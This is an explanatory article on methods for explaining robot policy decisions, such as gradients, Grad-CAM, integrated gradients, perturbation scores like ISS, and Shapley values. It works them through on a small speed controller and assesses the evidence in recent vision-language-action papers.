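# Explaining robot decisions: attention maps, feature attribution, extracted rules and counterfactuals compared

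## What is there to explain when a robot acts?

Explaining a robot's decision means saying why its control software produced one movement and not another. When engineers wrote that software as explicit rules, they could find the reason in the program. Many newer robots instead run on neural networks, which contain millions or billions of numerical weights set by training, and none of these weights is a readable rule such as "slow down near people". Researchers have therefore developed techniques to try to work out what drove a trained network's action. These include feature attribution, attention visualisation, rule extraction and counterfactual explanation. They address different questions about the same action, and their results are sometimes wrong.

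### Policies and how they learn

Such a robot's policy is the function that maps what it observes to its next action. The observation can include camera images, distance readings, the angles of the robot's joints (proprioception) and an instruction in words. The action is usually a few numbers, such as target joint angles, a wheel speed or the opening of a gripper.

Imitation learning is one of the two main ways engineers train policies. Somebody demonstrates the task, and training adjusts the network until it gives high probability to the demonstrated actions. Formally, training maximises the average of log π(a | o, ℓ) over all demonstrations, where π is the policy, o the observation, ℓ the instruction and a the demonstrator's action. The formula does not include the demonstrator's reasons for choosing that action.

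In reinforcement learning, the robot or a simulated copy tries actions and receives a numerical reward. Training favours actions that raise the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Many of these algorithms also estimate a value function, which *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) defines as the total reward to expect from a given state. An explanation can cite that estimate ("it turned left because the expected reward was higher there"), but a robot trained only by imitation doesn't have one.

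A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy built on a vision-language model, a network that has already learned from images and text, much of it from the web, to describe pictures and answer questions about them. *OpenVLA* (2024) presents an open-source example with 7 billion parameters that takes one camera image and an instruction. An image encoder converts the picture into patches, a small projector network converts the patches into the same format as words, and a language model processes patches and words together. The model outputs seven numbers, which *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes as a change in the pose of the arm's end. OpenVLA's developers sorted each number into one of 256 bins and reassigned the 256 least-used entries in the language model's vocabulary to represent the bins, so the model outputs a movement the same way it would output a sentence.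 It was trained on 970,000 demonstrations, and according to *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), many later systems use it as their backbone.

*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision-language-action model (VLA) that the company Physical Intelligence built for housework. The robot, which has two arms and wheels, tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. The model takes in images from several cameras and the state of the joints, and controls 18 or 19 quantities at once. It first writes a subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then computes the movement from the images, the joint state and that subtask. The original instruction affects the movement only through the subtask text, so the text is a real cause of the motion, but it doesn't explain why the network chose that subtask or why the arm took that path to the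 plate. The network produces the movement by refining random noise in ten steps, so the same scene may not produce exactly the same motion twice. Explaining one particular motion requires holding the noise fixed or averaging over it.

A later version of OpenVLA outputs continuous numbers instead of bins. π0.5 also has a successor, π\*0.6. The title of its paper, cited in *Potential-Guided Flow Matching for Vision-Language-Action Policy Improvement* (2026), describes it as a VLA that learns from experience.

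### Why an image classifier is easier

Baier, Keane and colleagues point out in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that much of the early work on explainable AI dealt with systems that make one isolated decision, typically neural networks that label images. A classifier outputs "cat" with some score, and an explanation can show which pixels raised that score. Robots differ from this case in several ways.

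A robot's action is continuous and has many dimensions. OpenVLA produces seven numbers at each step, and the part of the image that determines how far the hand moves left may be irrelevant to whether the gripper closes, so an explanation has to specify which number it concerns. People also ask why the robot slowed as much as it did, so an explanation has to account for the size of an action, which isn't necessary when explaining a classifier's label.

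A robot also works in a closed loop, in which each action changes what it observes next, so a small error can lead to a scene that no demonstration contained. *OpenVLA* reports that compressing its model to 8-bit precision to save memory reduced success on eight tasks from 71.3% to 58.1%, even though the compressed model predicted actions on recorded data about as accurately as the original. The paper attributes the loss to speed, because the 8-bit model produced only 1.2 actions per second on the hardware used, while the robot's controller was set up for 5. A 4-bit version, which was less precise but ran faster (3 actions per second), scored 71.9%. An explanation of a single action based on a single image could not have accounted for the 8-bit model's failure.

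Even a correct explanation of one action covers only part of what a person may want to know. Baier and colleagues note that feature attribution can identify the inputs behind an action without clarifying how the action serves the robot's longer-term goal or how the robot expects to handle the consequences. Some policies also predict several steps at once. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that the newer OpenVLA can execute such a chunk of steps open-loop, meaning it doesn't use a new observation until the chunk ends. The cause of a movement may then be an image from several steps earlier.

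The robot's own body is usually visible in its camera images too. π0.5 has cameras on both wrists, which will often have the gripper in view. If an explanation marks the gripper as important, the policy may be tracking the hand, as it should, or it may be inferring the robot's previous movement from the image and continuing it. The two are hard to tell apart from a heatmap. The joint sensors also measure where the hand is, so removing this information from only the images or only the sensor readings may hardly change the action, even when the policy depends on it heavily.

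Finally, there is little time to explain each decision. π0.5 issues 50 commands per second, and OpenVLA runs at about 6 steps per second on a fast consumer graphics card. An explanation method that reran OpenVLA 500 times in sequence, hiding a different part of the image each time, would take about 80 seconds to explain a single decision, and the arm would have finished its task by then.

### Four questions about one action

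All four families can produce post-hoc explanations, which are made after training for a policy that nobody designed to be readable. An explanation is intrinsic when the policy itself is readable, such as a short list of rules. Explanations can also be local, accounting for one decision, or global, describing the policy as a whole.

Feature attribution scores every input by how much it contributed to the action. Drawn over an image as a heatmap, the scores form a saliency map. Attention visualisation shows where the network gathered information while computing the action by displaying its attention weights, which are the shares that one token gives another when a transformer layer mixes information. Rule extraction looks for simple rules that would reproduce the behaviour by training a surrogate, such as a decision tree, to imitate the policy. A counterfactual explanation describes what small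 change to the scene would have made the robot act differently, or what would have happened had it acted differently.

Researchers have studied the four very unevenly. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reviewed more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and sorted them by what they explain and how.

| Family | Works counted by Saulières |
| --- | --- |
| Feature attribution | 10 that perturb the image, 7 that follow the network's gradients, 15 that use the general-purpose methods SHAP or LIME |
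| Attention visualisation | 15 |
| Rule extraction | 34 surrogates of a policy, 17 of them decision trees |
| Counterfactual explanation | 5 that alter the situation, 6 that alter a sequence of actions |

These figures describe explanations of reinforcement learning agents, and most of the saliency experiments used Atari video games, so they are a poor guide to what works on a VLA that learned by imitation. They do show how little the methods have been compared. Of the 238 papers squarely within the field, only 55 compared their explanations with those of another method, and the number that ran a user study was also 55.

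Faithfulness and plausibility are two standards for judging an explanation, and they are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what drove the policy's action. Cheng and colleagues describe the usual test, which is to remove whatever the explanation marks as critical and see whether the agent's performance drops. Plausibility is how right the explanation looks to a person. A heatmap centred on the cup that the robot is about to grasp would look plausible even if the network were steering by the edge of the table.

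### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known example of a policy acting on the wrong evidence. In this hypothetical case, two networks learn to drive by imitating a person. One receives camera images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both match the training data well, but only the second drives properly on the road, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

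The mistake is natural given the training objective. Braking lasts for a while, so in most frames where the human driver is braking, the light is already on from a moment before. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes a hazard on the road as the cause of both the braking and the light. The light predicts braking very well without causing it. The correlation no longer holds once the network drives by itself, because only braking turns the light on, and a network that brakes only when the light is on never starts to brake. A shortcut is a cue of this sort, which predicts the right action in the training data without causing it and fails when conditions change.

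The car is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues also measured the effect. They trained imitators on simple control tasks and Atari games, in one condition adding the previous action to what the network could observe (in the games, as a small symbol on the screen). Policies with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward, or never reached it. In Pong, the network with the extra symbol had the lower error on held-out demonstrations but played worse. The same paper reproduces results by Wang and colleagues from a realistic driving game, where a policy with access to the car's past positions predicted the expert better than one without, yet had 6.5 collisions compared with 3.4. Testing on held-out data cannot reveal a shortcut that also works on that data. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) later named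 the most common form the copycat problem, in which the imitator repeats its previous action.

Shortcuts persist in newer architectures. In *What Matters, When?*, Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained an imitation policy called ACT to pick up an object and put it in a container. It succeeded 99.7% of the time in clean simulated scenes, but only 14.0% of the time with look-alike objects and containers nearby. When the only decoys were objects of the target's colour, the policy picked the right object in 39.2% of runs, but in those runs it lifted and placed the object almost as reliably as before. The policy could still perform the movements but was applying them to the wrong object. On a physical arm, the same kind of policy fell from 17 and 16 successes out of 20 on the two tasks to none on either. Their test of π0.5 was too small to establish that a large VLA takes the same shortcut,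 and they do not claim that it does.

Suppose someone asks the confused car why it braked and receives a saliency map. If the map highlights a pedestrian, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, and it hides a dangerous policy. If the map highlights the brake light, the explanation is faithful but the policy is bad. A developer who judges maps by how sensible they look would keep the first and discard the second as a malfunction of the explanation method. A wrong explanation calls for a better method, while a bad policy calls for retraining, perhaps with the dashboard masked. Faithfulness alone does not reveal that the light is a bad reason to brake. To find that out, the developer must know something about driving, or switch the light on and off in front of a human driver and observe that the driver's braking does not change.

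### A controller small enough to check by hand

With a real VLA nobody knows the correct explanation in advance, which makes it difficult to catch a method in an error. A very small policy avoids the problem. Take a wheeled robot in a corridor with two inputs: d, the distance to the nearest obstacle in metres, and p, which is 1 if its camera system detects a person and 0 if it does not. Its policy sets the speed in metres per second:

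speed = min(1, d/2) × (1 − 0.8p)

The first factor lets the robot travel at full speed when the obstacle is at least 2 metres away and slows it in proportion below that. The second cuts the speed by 80% when a person is present. The controller runs in a closed loop, since the speed it sets now helps determine d a moment later.

The robot comes within 1 metre of an obstacle while a person is present, so d = 1 and p = 1. The first factor is 0.5 and the second is 0.2, so the robot moves at 0.1 m/s. To say that it "slowed", we need another speed for comparison. A natural choice is its speed in an open corridor with nobody in it, where d = 2 and p = 0, both factors equal 1, and the robot moves at 1.0 m/s. Values like these, which stand in for the absence of an input, form a reference input. A different reference input would change the size of the effect to explain.

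Compared with this reference, the robot slowed by 0.9 m/s. We can see the formula, but it doesn't determine how much of that slowdown is due to the obstacle and how much to the person, because both inputs differ from the reference and their effects multiply.

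## Which part of the image changed the action?

Researchers compute the scores behind a saliency map in two ways. They can differentiate the action with respect to each pixel, which gives the effect of a very small change in that pixel, or they can blur or cover part of the image, run the policy again and measure how much the action changes. Both methods have several versions, which give different estimates of how much the obstacle and the person each contributed to the speed controller's 0.9 m/s slowdown.

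### Gradients

The simplest saliency map is the gradient,

gᵢ = ∂a / ∂xᵢ

where a is one number in the action and xᵢ is the value of pixel i. One backward pass through the network, the same computation that adjusts the weights during training, yields the derivative for every pixel at once.

For the speed controller at d = 1 and p = 1, the derivative with respect to distance is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so moving the obstacle a little further away raises the speed at a rate of 0.1 m/s per metre. If p could take values between 0 and 1, the derivative with respect to p would be −0.8 × 0.5 = −0.4. These are slopes at the robot's present situation, and they can't divide up the 0.9 m/s between the inputs because they are calculated without the reference input. They also have different units, since one is per metre and the other is per person. Pixels all share a unit, but a robot policy usually takes joint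 angles as well as images, so its derivatives usually have different units too.

The gradient can also be zero for an input that affects the robot's speed. At d = 3 and p = 0, the robot travels at full speed, and moving the obstacle slightly nearer or further changes nothing. The gradient in d is therefore zero, but it would be badly wrong to conclude that the robot ignores obstacles, because an obstacle at 1 metre would halve its speed.

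Gradient maps can also fail on images. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) found that gradient maps of game-playing networks were generally poor. They argued that the gradient describes whichever pixel changes would move the output fastest, and that such changes tend to produce images unlike any real scene. The derivative is correct, but it describes how the network would respond to images the camera would never take.

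### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2017 for image classifiers, works on a coarser grid than single pixels. A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of feature maps, each a small grid recording where some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes a late stack and computes

wₖ = average over the grid of ∂y / ∂Aₖ

map = max(0, Σₖ wₖ Aₖ)

where Aₖ is the k-th feature map and y is the output to explain. The weight wₖ is how much y rises, on average, as pattern k gets stronger. The method adds up the feature maps in proportion to their weights, sets negative totals to zero and stretches the small grid over the image.

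Discarding the negative totals makes sense for a classifier, where y is the score for "cat" and the user wants the evidence for a cat. But when y is the robot's speed, a pedestrian lowers y, so the pedestrian's region gets a negative total and disappears from the map. Anyone who wants to know what slowed the robot has to use minus the speed as y.

Choosing y is even harder when the action has many dimensions, and recent robot papers make different choices. If the policy picks from a list of actions, y can be the score of the chosen action, as in a classifier, and *Resolving State-Representation Mismatch* (2026) differentiates that score. *Act to See, See to Act* (2025) uses only the outputs for the horizontal position of the arm's end. *PointMapPolicy* (2025), whose policy refines noise into a movement, uses the training loss. *DynaFLIP* (2026) uses the negative squared error between the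 predicted action and the correct one.

An error-based target changes what the map means. The derivative of −(a − a\*)², where a\* is the correct action, is −2(a − a\*) × ∂a/∂x. If the policy predicts the correct action exactly, this derivative is zero for every pixel and the map is blank, even though the policy used the image to compute the action. *DynaFLIP* correctly describes its maps as showing the regions that support accurate prediction, which is different from showing the regions that determined the movement.

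Developers often judge such maps by eye. In *Rethinking Implicit Spatial Representation in Visuomotor Policy Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of condensing an image encoder's output. The method whose saliency maps were most concentrated on the task objects also had the highest success rate, averaging 90.0% on three simulated tasks against 70.7% to 81.1% for the others. The success rates are solid evidence that this method works better, but the maps show only that focusing on the objects is a plausible reason.

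### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, bring in the reference input. The method moves in small steps from the reference x′ to the actual input x, takes the gradient at every step, and averages:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the actual output and the reference output. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) relies on the same property when it applies the integral to the internal values of a language model, using either zero or an average over the data as the reference.

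For the speed controller, the path runs from d = 2, p = 0 to d = 1, p = 1. At a fraction α of the way along it, d = 2 − α and p = α. The distance score is −1 times the average of (1 − 0.8α)/2 along the path, which gives −0.3. The person score is the average of −0.8 × (2 − α)/2, which is −0.6. The two scores add up to −0.9, the full slowdown.

However, the path passes through situations that cannot happen. At its midpoint the controller receives p = 0.5, or half a person, and the formula happens to give a sensible result there. A neural network may not do so when given an image halfway between a blurred one and a sharp one, because its training did not require sensible outputs for such images.

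The answer also depends on the reference. At d = 3 and p = 0, the open-corridor reference of d = 2 gives a distance score of zero, because neither distance slows the robot. With a reference of d = 0, where the robot would stand still, the distance score is the full 1.0 m/s. Both scores are right, but the first explains why the robot isn't going faster than in an open corridor, and the second explains why it is moving at all.

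*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) applies integrated gradients to robots that follow spoken-style directions through buildings. The policies generate their actions as text, so the method holds the generated sequence fixed and attributes the network's score for that sequence to its inputs. This gives the method a single number to explain, but the score doesn't measure how far off course a different action would have taken the robot.

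### Changing the image and running the policy again

Perturbation methods replace part of the input and compare the new action with the old one, so they don't need derivatives. For the speed controller at d = 1 and p = 1, resetting only the distance to its reference of 2 metres raises the speed from 0.1 to 0.2 m/s, so distance scores 0.1. Resetting only the person input to 0 raises the speed to 0.5 m/s, so the person scores 0.4. The two scores add up to 0.5, less than the total slowdown of 0.9 m/s.

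The missing 0.4 comes from the multiplication. While the person is present, removing the obstacle changes little because the robot has to move very slowly anyway. Each reset measures what one input adds on top of the other, so neither score includes the part that both produce together. Shapley values, a method from game theory, account for this part by also considering combined resets.

Greydanus and colleagues brought perturbation to game-playing networks. Their method blurs a small round patch of the screen and computes

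S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

where π(I) is the list of scores that the network gives to the possible moves and I′ is the image with the blurred patch. They repeated this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which on an 80 × 80 screen means 256 runs of the network per frame. In Pong, the map of a strong agent preparing its winning shot showed its own paddle and hardly anything else, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent had memorised a sequence that reliably beat one predictable opponent.

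This score counts a change in any move, including moves the agent didn't make. In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) gave the example of a chess position where removing the white queen changes the value of every move, so the map highlights the queen even when it has nothing to do with the move played. Their method, SARFA, converts the values of all legal moves into shares and measures the drop Δp in the chosen move's share. It also computes K, which is near 1 when the other moves keep their values relative to one another and falls towards 0 when they don't. The saliency is the harmonic mean 2KΔp/(K + Δp), which is low if either number is low. Forty chess players solved 72.4% of puzzles with SARFA's maps, 56.7% with no map and 40.8% with maps made by the Greydanus method.

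SARFA needs a list of alternative moves with a value for each, and a policy that outputs joint angles has no such list.

Researchers must also choose what to put in place of a covered region. Greydanus and colleagues blurred the region because a grey square adds edges and colours that the network may react to. *VLA-Trace* (2026) masks the target, the gripper, the robot's body or the background in four families of VLA, and it uses several replacement styles because each removes different cues. For instance, blurring a cup still leaves its position visible, while painting over it with table hides the position too. If the action changes in only one of these cases, the difference helps show which cues affected it.

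### When the action is continuous

For a policy that outputs continuous numbers, the usual score is the squared difference between its actions on the intact and altered images, ‖a − a′‖². This score is easy to compute and needs no list of alternative actions, but it discards much of the information about how the action changed.

Squaring the effect discards its direction. Removing the person speeds the robot up, but the squared score would be the same if it slowed the robot down by the same amount. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), which changes the instruction instead of the image, makes the related point that a large deviation does not show that the arm is moving towards the object named in the instruction. Squaring also exaggerates the contrast between effects. The controller's one-at-a-time effects of 0.1 and 0.4 become 0.01 and 0.16, so their ratio rises from 4 to 16.

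The sum also runs over all action dimensions. If an arm's action consists of seven joint angles and a gripper command, a region that affects only the gripper changes just one of the eight terms, even though closing the gripper at the wrong moment ruins the grasp. The developer has to decide how many degrees of rotation should count the same as a centimetre of travel. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* compares where the robot would end up under the original and altered action sequences, converting between turns and distance at a fixed rate, so the score at least has a physical meaning.

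The hardest case is a policy with several good movements to choose from. Suppose an arm can reach round a bottle on the left or on the right. Blurring a patch of wall might switch the policy from left to right. The squared difference between the two movements would be large, so the wall would dominate the map, even though either path would have worked and the wall may only have broken a tie. Averaging many sampled movements doesn't solve this, because the average of the left and right paths goes through the bottle.

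### The Interventional Significance Score

The most developed perturbation method for VLAs in 2026 is the Interventional Significance Score (ISS), which Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) presented in *Embodied Interpretability* at the International Conference on Machine Learning. It adapts RISE, a 2018 method for image classifiers that covers many random parts of the image at once instead of one patch at a time. For each frame, ISS works as follows.

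1. Run the policy on the intact camera images and record the action a\*.
2. Make a random mask on a 7 × 7 grid, keeping each cell with probability q, and enlarge it to the size of the image.
3. Leave the kept parts sharp and replace the rest with a blurred copy of the image.
4. Run the policy on the result and compute the squared change in the action, δ = ‖a − a\*‖².
5. Add δ to the score of every pixel that the mask covered.
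6. Repeat for 100 masks, then divide all scores by 100 × (1 − q), the number of times that a mask covers each pixel on average.

The method can save time by skipping frames and interpolating between the maps. A pixel's final score estimates the average action change over all masks that cover it. ISS covers many regions at once, so it can detect pairs of inputs that matter jointly, which resetting inputs one at a time would miss.

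We can use the speed controller to see how the score behaves. Covering an input here means resetting it to its reference value. We also add a third input, the colour of the wall, which the controller ignores.

| Covered inputs | Speed (m/s) | Squared change δ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither distance nor person | 0.1 | 0 |
| Distance only | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Person only | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| Distance and person | 1.0 | 0.81 |

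With q = 0.3, a mask that covers the distance also covers the person 70% of the time, so the distance scores 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.57. The person scores 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.615. The wall colour scores 0.43, the average δ over all masks, because its score includes the effect of covering other inputs at the same time.

Zhang and colleagues note that the score has no natural zero and that subtracting the same constant from every region would leave the ranking unchanged. This is correct, and the ranking here is as it should be: person, distance, wall. But the scores cannot be read as shares of responsibility. They also depend on the meaning of q, which the algorithm defines as the probability of keeping a cell but the table of settings calls the mask ratio. If masks cover 30% of the image instead of 70%, the controller's three scores become 0.25, 0.355 and 0.11, which are much more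 clearly separated.

Random masking adds some noise to the scores. Under the keep-probability reading, a cell that the masks happen to cover 75 times instead of the expected 70 scores about 7% higher for that reason alone. The top tenth of a 49-cell map is only about five cells, so this noise can change which cells are included. More masks would reduce the error. Zhang and colleagues chose 100 because that setting gave the smallest average action change, but the number of masks has no systematic effect on that average, and a small action change isn't a sign of an accurate map.

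### The Nuisance Mass Ratio

To turn maps into a number, Zhang and colleagues divide each image into the robot itself, the objects and surfaces that the task needs, and everything else, such as wall colours, reflections and distractor objects. They call the last part the nuisance region. The Nuisance Mass Ratio is the fraction of the most important pixels that lie in it:

NMR@k = |Hₖ ∩ nuisance| / |Hₖ|

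where Hₖ is the set of pixels in the top k% of the ISS map. A policy that relied only on the robot and the task objects would score near 0.

The paper describes the calculation in three ways. Its formal definition fills Hₖ with the regions that hold the top k% of the total score, the appendix on results takes the highest-scoring pixels, and another appendix divides the score inside the nuisance region by the score of the whole image. The last version would give the speed controller a ratio of 0.43/1.62, or 27%, for a wall colour that it ignores. Taking the highest-scoring pixels avoids this problem, and the appendix on results describes this method for the main result.

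A policy with a low ratio can still rely on a shortcut. For example, a copycat policy that steers by the image of its own gripper would get a very low ratio, because the robot's body counts as relevant.

### How good is the evidence for ISS?

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 18 simulated tasks, then tested it on those and 23 unseen tasks, with 25 trials per task for each of five random seeds. Across the resulting data points, NMR@10 had a correlation of −0.77 with task success, meaning that the robot failed more often when more of the important pixels lay in the background.

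That correlation is strong, but there are reasons to discount it. Zhang and colleagues tried five cut-offs (1, 5, 10, 15 and 20%) and highlighted the best. They report that the others were only slightly weaker, so this probably matters little. The sample size is a larger concern. Five seeds times 41 tasks makes 205 points, but 13 of the 18 seen tasks had exactly the same success rate under all five seeds, so the effective sample size is closer to 41.

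Pooling seen and unseen tasks is the most serious problem. The policy succeeded 59% of the time on seen tasks and 24% on unseen ones. If its maps are also more scattered on unseen tasks, the difference between the groups would produce a negative correlation even if the ratio did not predict which tasks within a group would fail. Separate correlations for the two groups would show whether it does. Tasks also differ in how much of the picture is background and in how much precision they require. Three seen tasks, including placing a ring on a peg, had no successes, and background reliance is unlikely to explain all of those failures. The correlation supports using the ratio to decide which tasks to inspect first, but it does not establish that lowering the ratio would make the robot succeed.

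The ratio also depends on the camera. In a jar-closing task, under four kinds of image disturbance, it was between 0.02 and 0.15 for the wrist camera and between 0.24 and 0.56 for the front camera. The wrist camera's view is mostly gripper and jar, so some of this gap must come from the difference in view.

A second experiment tested whether the maps change along with the policy's actions. Zhang and colleagues disturbed the nuisance regions of 1,000 episodes by changing textures, warping shapes or covering patches, then correlated the change in the action with the change in the map. The correlations were 0.78, 0.64 and 0.72 for ISS, compared with 0.64, 0.49 and 0.56 for attention maps and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.40 for maps of the size of the network's internal values.

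The test favors ISS because it scores maps by how closely they track changes in the action, and ISS builds its maps from such changes. The patch disturbance also uses ISS's own masking procedure. The attention maps came from the image encoder, which processes the picture before the instruction enters, so they would be identical for "pick up the cup" and "pick up the bowl". Beating them is weak evidence that ISS would also beat attention maps taken from later in the network.

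A faithful map may not pass this test. With nobody present and the obstacle less than 2 metres away, the controller sets the speed to d/2, where d is the distance to the obstacle. The gradient is correctly 0.5 at every distance, while the speed varies from 0 to 1 m/s. The map therefore stays the same as the action changes, so a correct explanation would show no correlation. The usual test of faithfulness, removing what the map marks, avoids this problem.

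The theory behind ISS also relies on assumptions that π0.5 may not meet. Zhang and colleagues justify the squared action change by treating the policy as a bell curve of fixed width σ around one best action. The divergence between two action distributions is then ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²/(2σ²), where μ₁ and μ₂ are the two best actions. But because π0.5 starts from random noise, it can represent several distinct options. Zhang and colleagues, who tested only π0.5, acknowledge that the score fails where a policy has such options, but they use plots of the arm's paths on four tasks to argue that π0.5 mostly follows one trend.

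One ISS explanation takes 5.18 seconds, while one run of the policy takes 0.079 seconds. In Zhang and colleagues' setup, π0.5 computes a new chunk of movement every 0.4 seconds, so the robot would make about 13 more decisions before the explanation of the first was ready. They recommend ISS for analysis after the fact.

### Acting on the sensitivity

Other researchers use perturbation sensitivity to change what the robot does. *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (Hancock, Ren and Majumdar, 2024) introduces BYOVLA, a system that edits distractors out of the camera image. A vision-language model lists objects irrelevant to the task, and a segmentation model finds their outlines. BYOVLA then blurs each object and measures how far the planned hand movement shifts. If the average shift exceeds 2 millimetres, it paints the object out before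 the image reaches the policy.

Octo, one of the two policies Hancock and colleagues used, gives a slightly different movement each time, so BYOVLA draws five samples for both the original and the blurred image and averages the distances. Two sets of samples from the same image would also differ, so even an object with no influence scores above zero, and the threshold has to be higher than that score. The researchers set the threshold partly by trial runs in their own toy kitchen.

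On a real arm, Octo put a carrot on a plate in 67% of trials without clutter. Five distracting objects cut the success rate by 40%, and BYOVLA restored it to 67%. Painting out every irrelevant object did not restore it, nor did choosing the objects with a Grad-CAM map. Hancock and colleagues suggest that removing everything made the kitchen look unlike Octo's training data, which contained clutter. The recovery with BYOVLA is better evidence for a saliency method than a comparison of heatmaps, because the robot would have kept failing if the method had picked the wrong objects. But the experiment had only 30 trials per method and tested only one way of adapting Grad-CAM to a transformer, at one layer. With OpenVLA, painting out every irrelevant object and painting out only those the model was sensitive to both added 20 to 25% to the success rate, so measuring sensitivity had no visible benefit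 there.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causality-aware Infer-diagnose-refine Framework for Test-time Modality Adaptation in VLA Models*, apply the idea to whole input channels. Their system replaces the entire image with zeros, then does the same with the joint readings, and compares the two changes in the action. For a model called X-VLA, the share due to the image was 29.6% on one benchmark and 93.4% on another, mainly because the effect of removing the joint readings fell from 1.59 to 0.07. The effect of removing the image rose only from 0.67 to 0.99. When the image's effect is below a threshold, the system shifts the action further in the direction the image was already moving it. The researchers report better overall performance across four VLAs. The rule is justified only if low sensitivity to the image is a fault, which it may not be while an arm crosses empty space.

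Training can use the same measurements. *What to Ignore, What to React* (2026) rewards a policy for keeping its action when distractors or textures change and for changing it when the target object moves. *PerturBot* (2026) adds artificial distractors to π0.5's wrist images during training, then tests the policy with physical objects so that it cannot succeed by detecting signs of image editing.

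Most of these scores compare actions at a single moment, but a robot runs in a closed loop, where each action affects later inputs. Suppose the speed controller is driving straight at its obstacle from 1 metre away, with the person present. Resetting the person's input adds 0.4 m/s and resetting the distance adds only 0.1 m/s, so the person looks four times as important. But if the person's input stays reset, the robot still slows as it approaches and never quite reaches the obstacle. If the distance input stays at 2 metres instead, the robot continues at 0.2 m/s and hits the obstacle after five seconds. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) addresses this by removing an input during one phase of a task, letting the robot continue from the resulting state, and scoring the input by whether the task still succeeds.

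## How do Shapley values divide credit among a robot's inputs?

The obstacle and the person jointly produce 0.4 m/s of the speed controller's slowdown, so an explanation that gives each input a single score has to divide that part between them. Shapley values divide it using a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. Lundberg and Lee's software package SHAP (Shapley additive explanations, 2017) popularised the rule for machine learning.

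### Averaging over every order

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates the rule with a parliament of 100 members. Parties A and B have 49 seats each, party C has 2, and a vote needs a majority. The parties join a coalition one at a time. Whichever party joins second gives the coalition a majority, so it gets the credit for that order. Each party joins second in two of the six possible orders, so each scores 1/3, and party C has as much voting power as the other two despite its 2 seats.

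For a robot, the inputs take the place of the parties and the action takes the place of the vote. Let v(C) be the action that the policy produces when it has only the inputs in the set C. The Shapley value of input i, out of n inputs, is

φᵢ = Σ_C [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

where the sum runs over every set C of the other inputs. The second bracket is the change in the action when input i joins C. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in C come before i. The formula therefore gives the average change that input i makes, over all orders of adding the inputs.

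The speed controller has two inputs, so they can join in only two orders. Until an input joins, it keeps its reference value, which is 2 metres for the distance and 0 for the person.

| Order | Speed at each step (m/s) | Change due to distance | Change due to person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance, then person | 1.0, 0.5, 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Person, then distance | 1.0, 0.2, 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.8 |
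| Average | | −0.3 | −0.6 |

The averages add up to −0.9, the full slowdown. Each input's Shapley value is the score from resetting that input alone plus half of the shared 0.4.

Integrated gradients also gave −0.3 and −0.6, but the two methods do not always agree. Moving the reference obstacle from 2 to 3 metres away leaves the robot's reference speed at 1.0 m/s, so the numbers in the table and the Shapley values stay the same. The integrated gradients change to −0.2 and −0.7, because along the first half of the path the obstacle is too far away to affect the speed, while the person input already does.

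Four axioms justify the formula. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to the difference between the action with all inputs and the action with none. Symmetry requires two inputs that make the same difference to every set to get the same score. Nullity requires an input that makes no difference to any set to get zero. Linearity requires that if a policy is a weighted average of two others, its scores are the same weighted average of theirs. Shapley proved that only his formula satisfies all four. Resetting inputs one at a time, for example, violates efficiency, and giving every input an equal share violates nullity.

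These guarantees cover how the formula divides v, not whether v describes the policy correctly. Defining v always requires an assumption about the missing inputs, because a network built for eight inputs has no defined output when it receives three.

### What it means to remove an input

The calculation above replaced missing inputs with fixed reference values. SHAP usually averages over recorded data instead, and there are two common ways to do this.

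To compare them, we can add a third sensor that measures the brightness of the floor, a reading the controller's formula ignores. The obstacle stays at 1 metre. Suppose that a person is present half the time and that the floor is bright exactly when a person is there. The robot drives at 0.1 m/s with a person present and at 0.5 m/s without one, so its average speed is 0.3 m/s. With a person present, the slowdown to explain is now 0.2 m/s instead of 0.9, because we compare the robot's speed with its average in this corridor rather than its speed in an open one.

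Marginal removal fills in the missing inputs with values from randomly chosen recordings, regardless of the remaining inputs. Conditional removal uses only recordings that match the remaining inputs.

| Inputs kept | Average speed, marginal removal (m/s) | Average speed, conditional removal (m/s) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Person only | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Brightness only | 0.3 | 0.1 |
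| Both | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Marginal removal assigns −0.2 to the person and 0 to the brightness. Conditional removal assigns −0.1 to each, because a bright floor always means a person is present.

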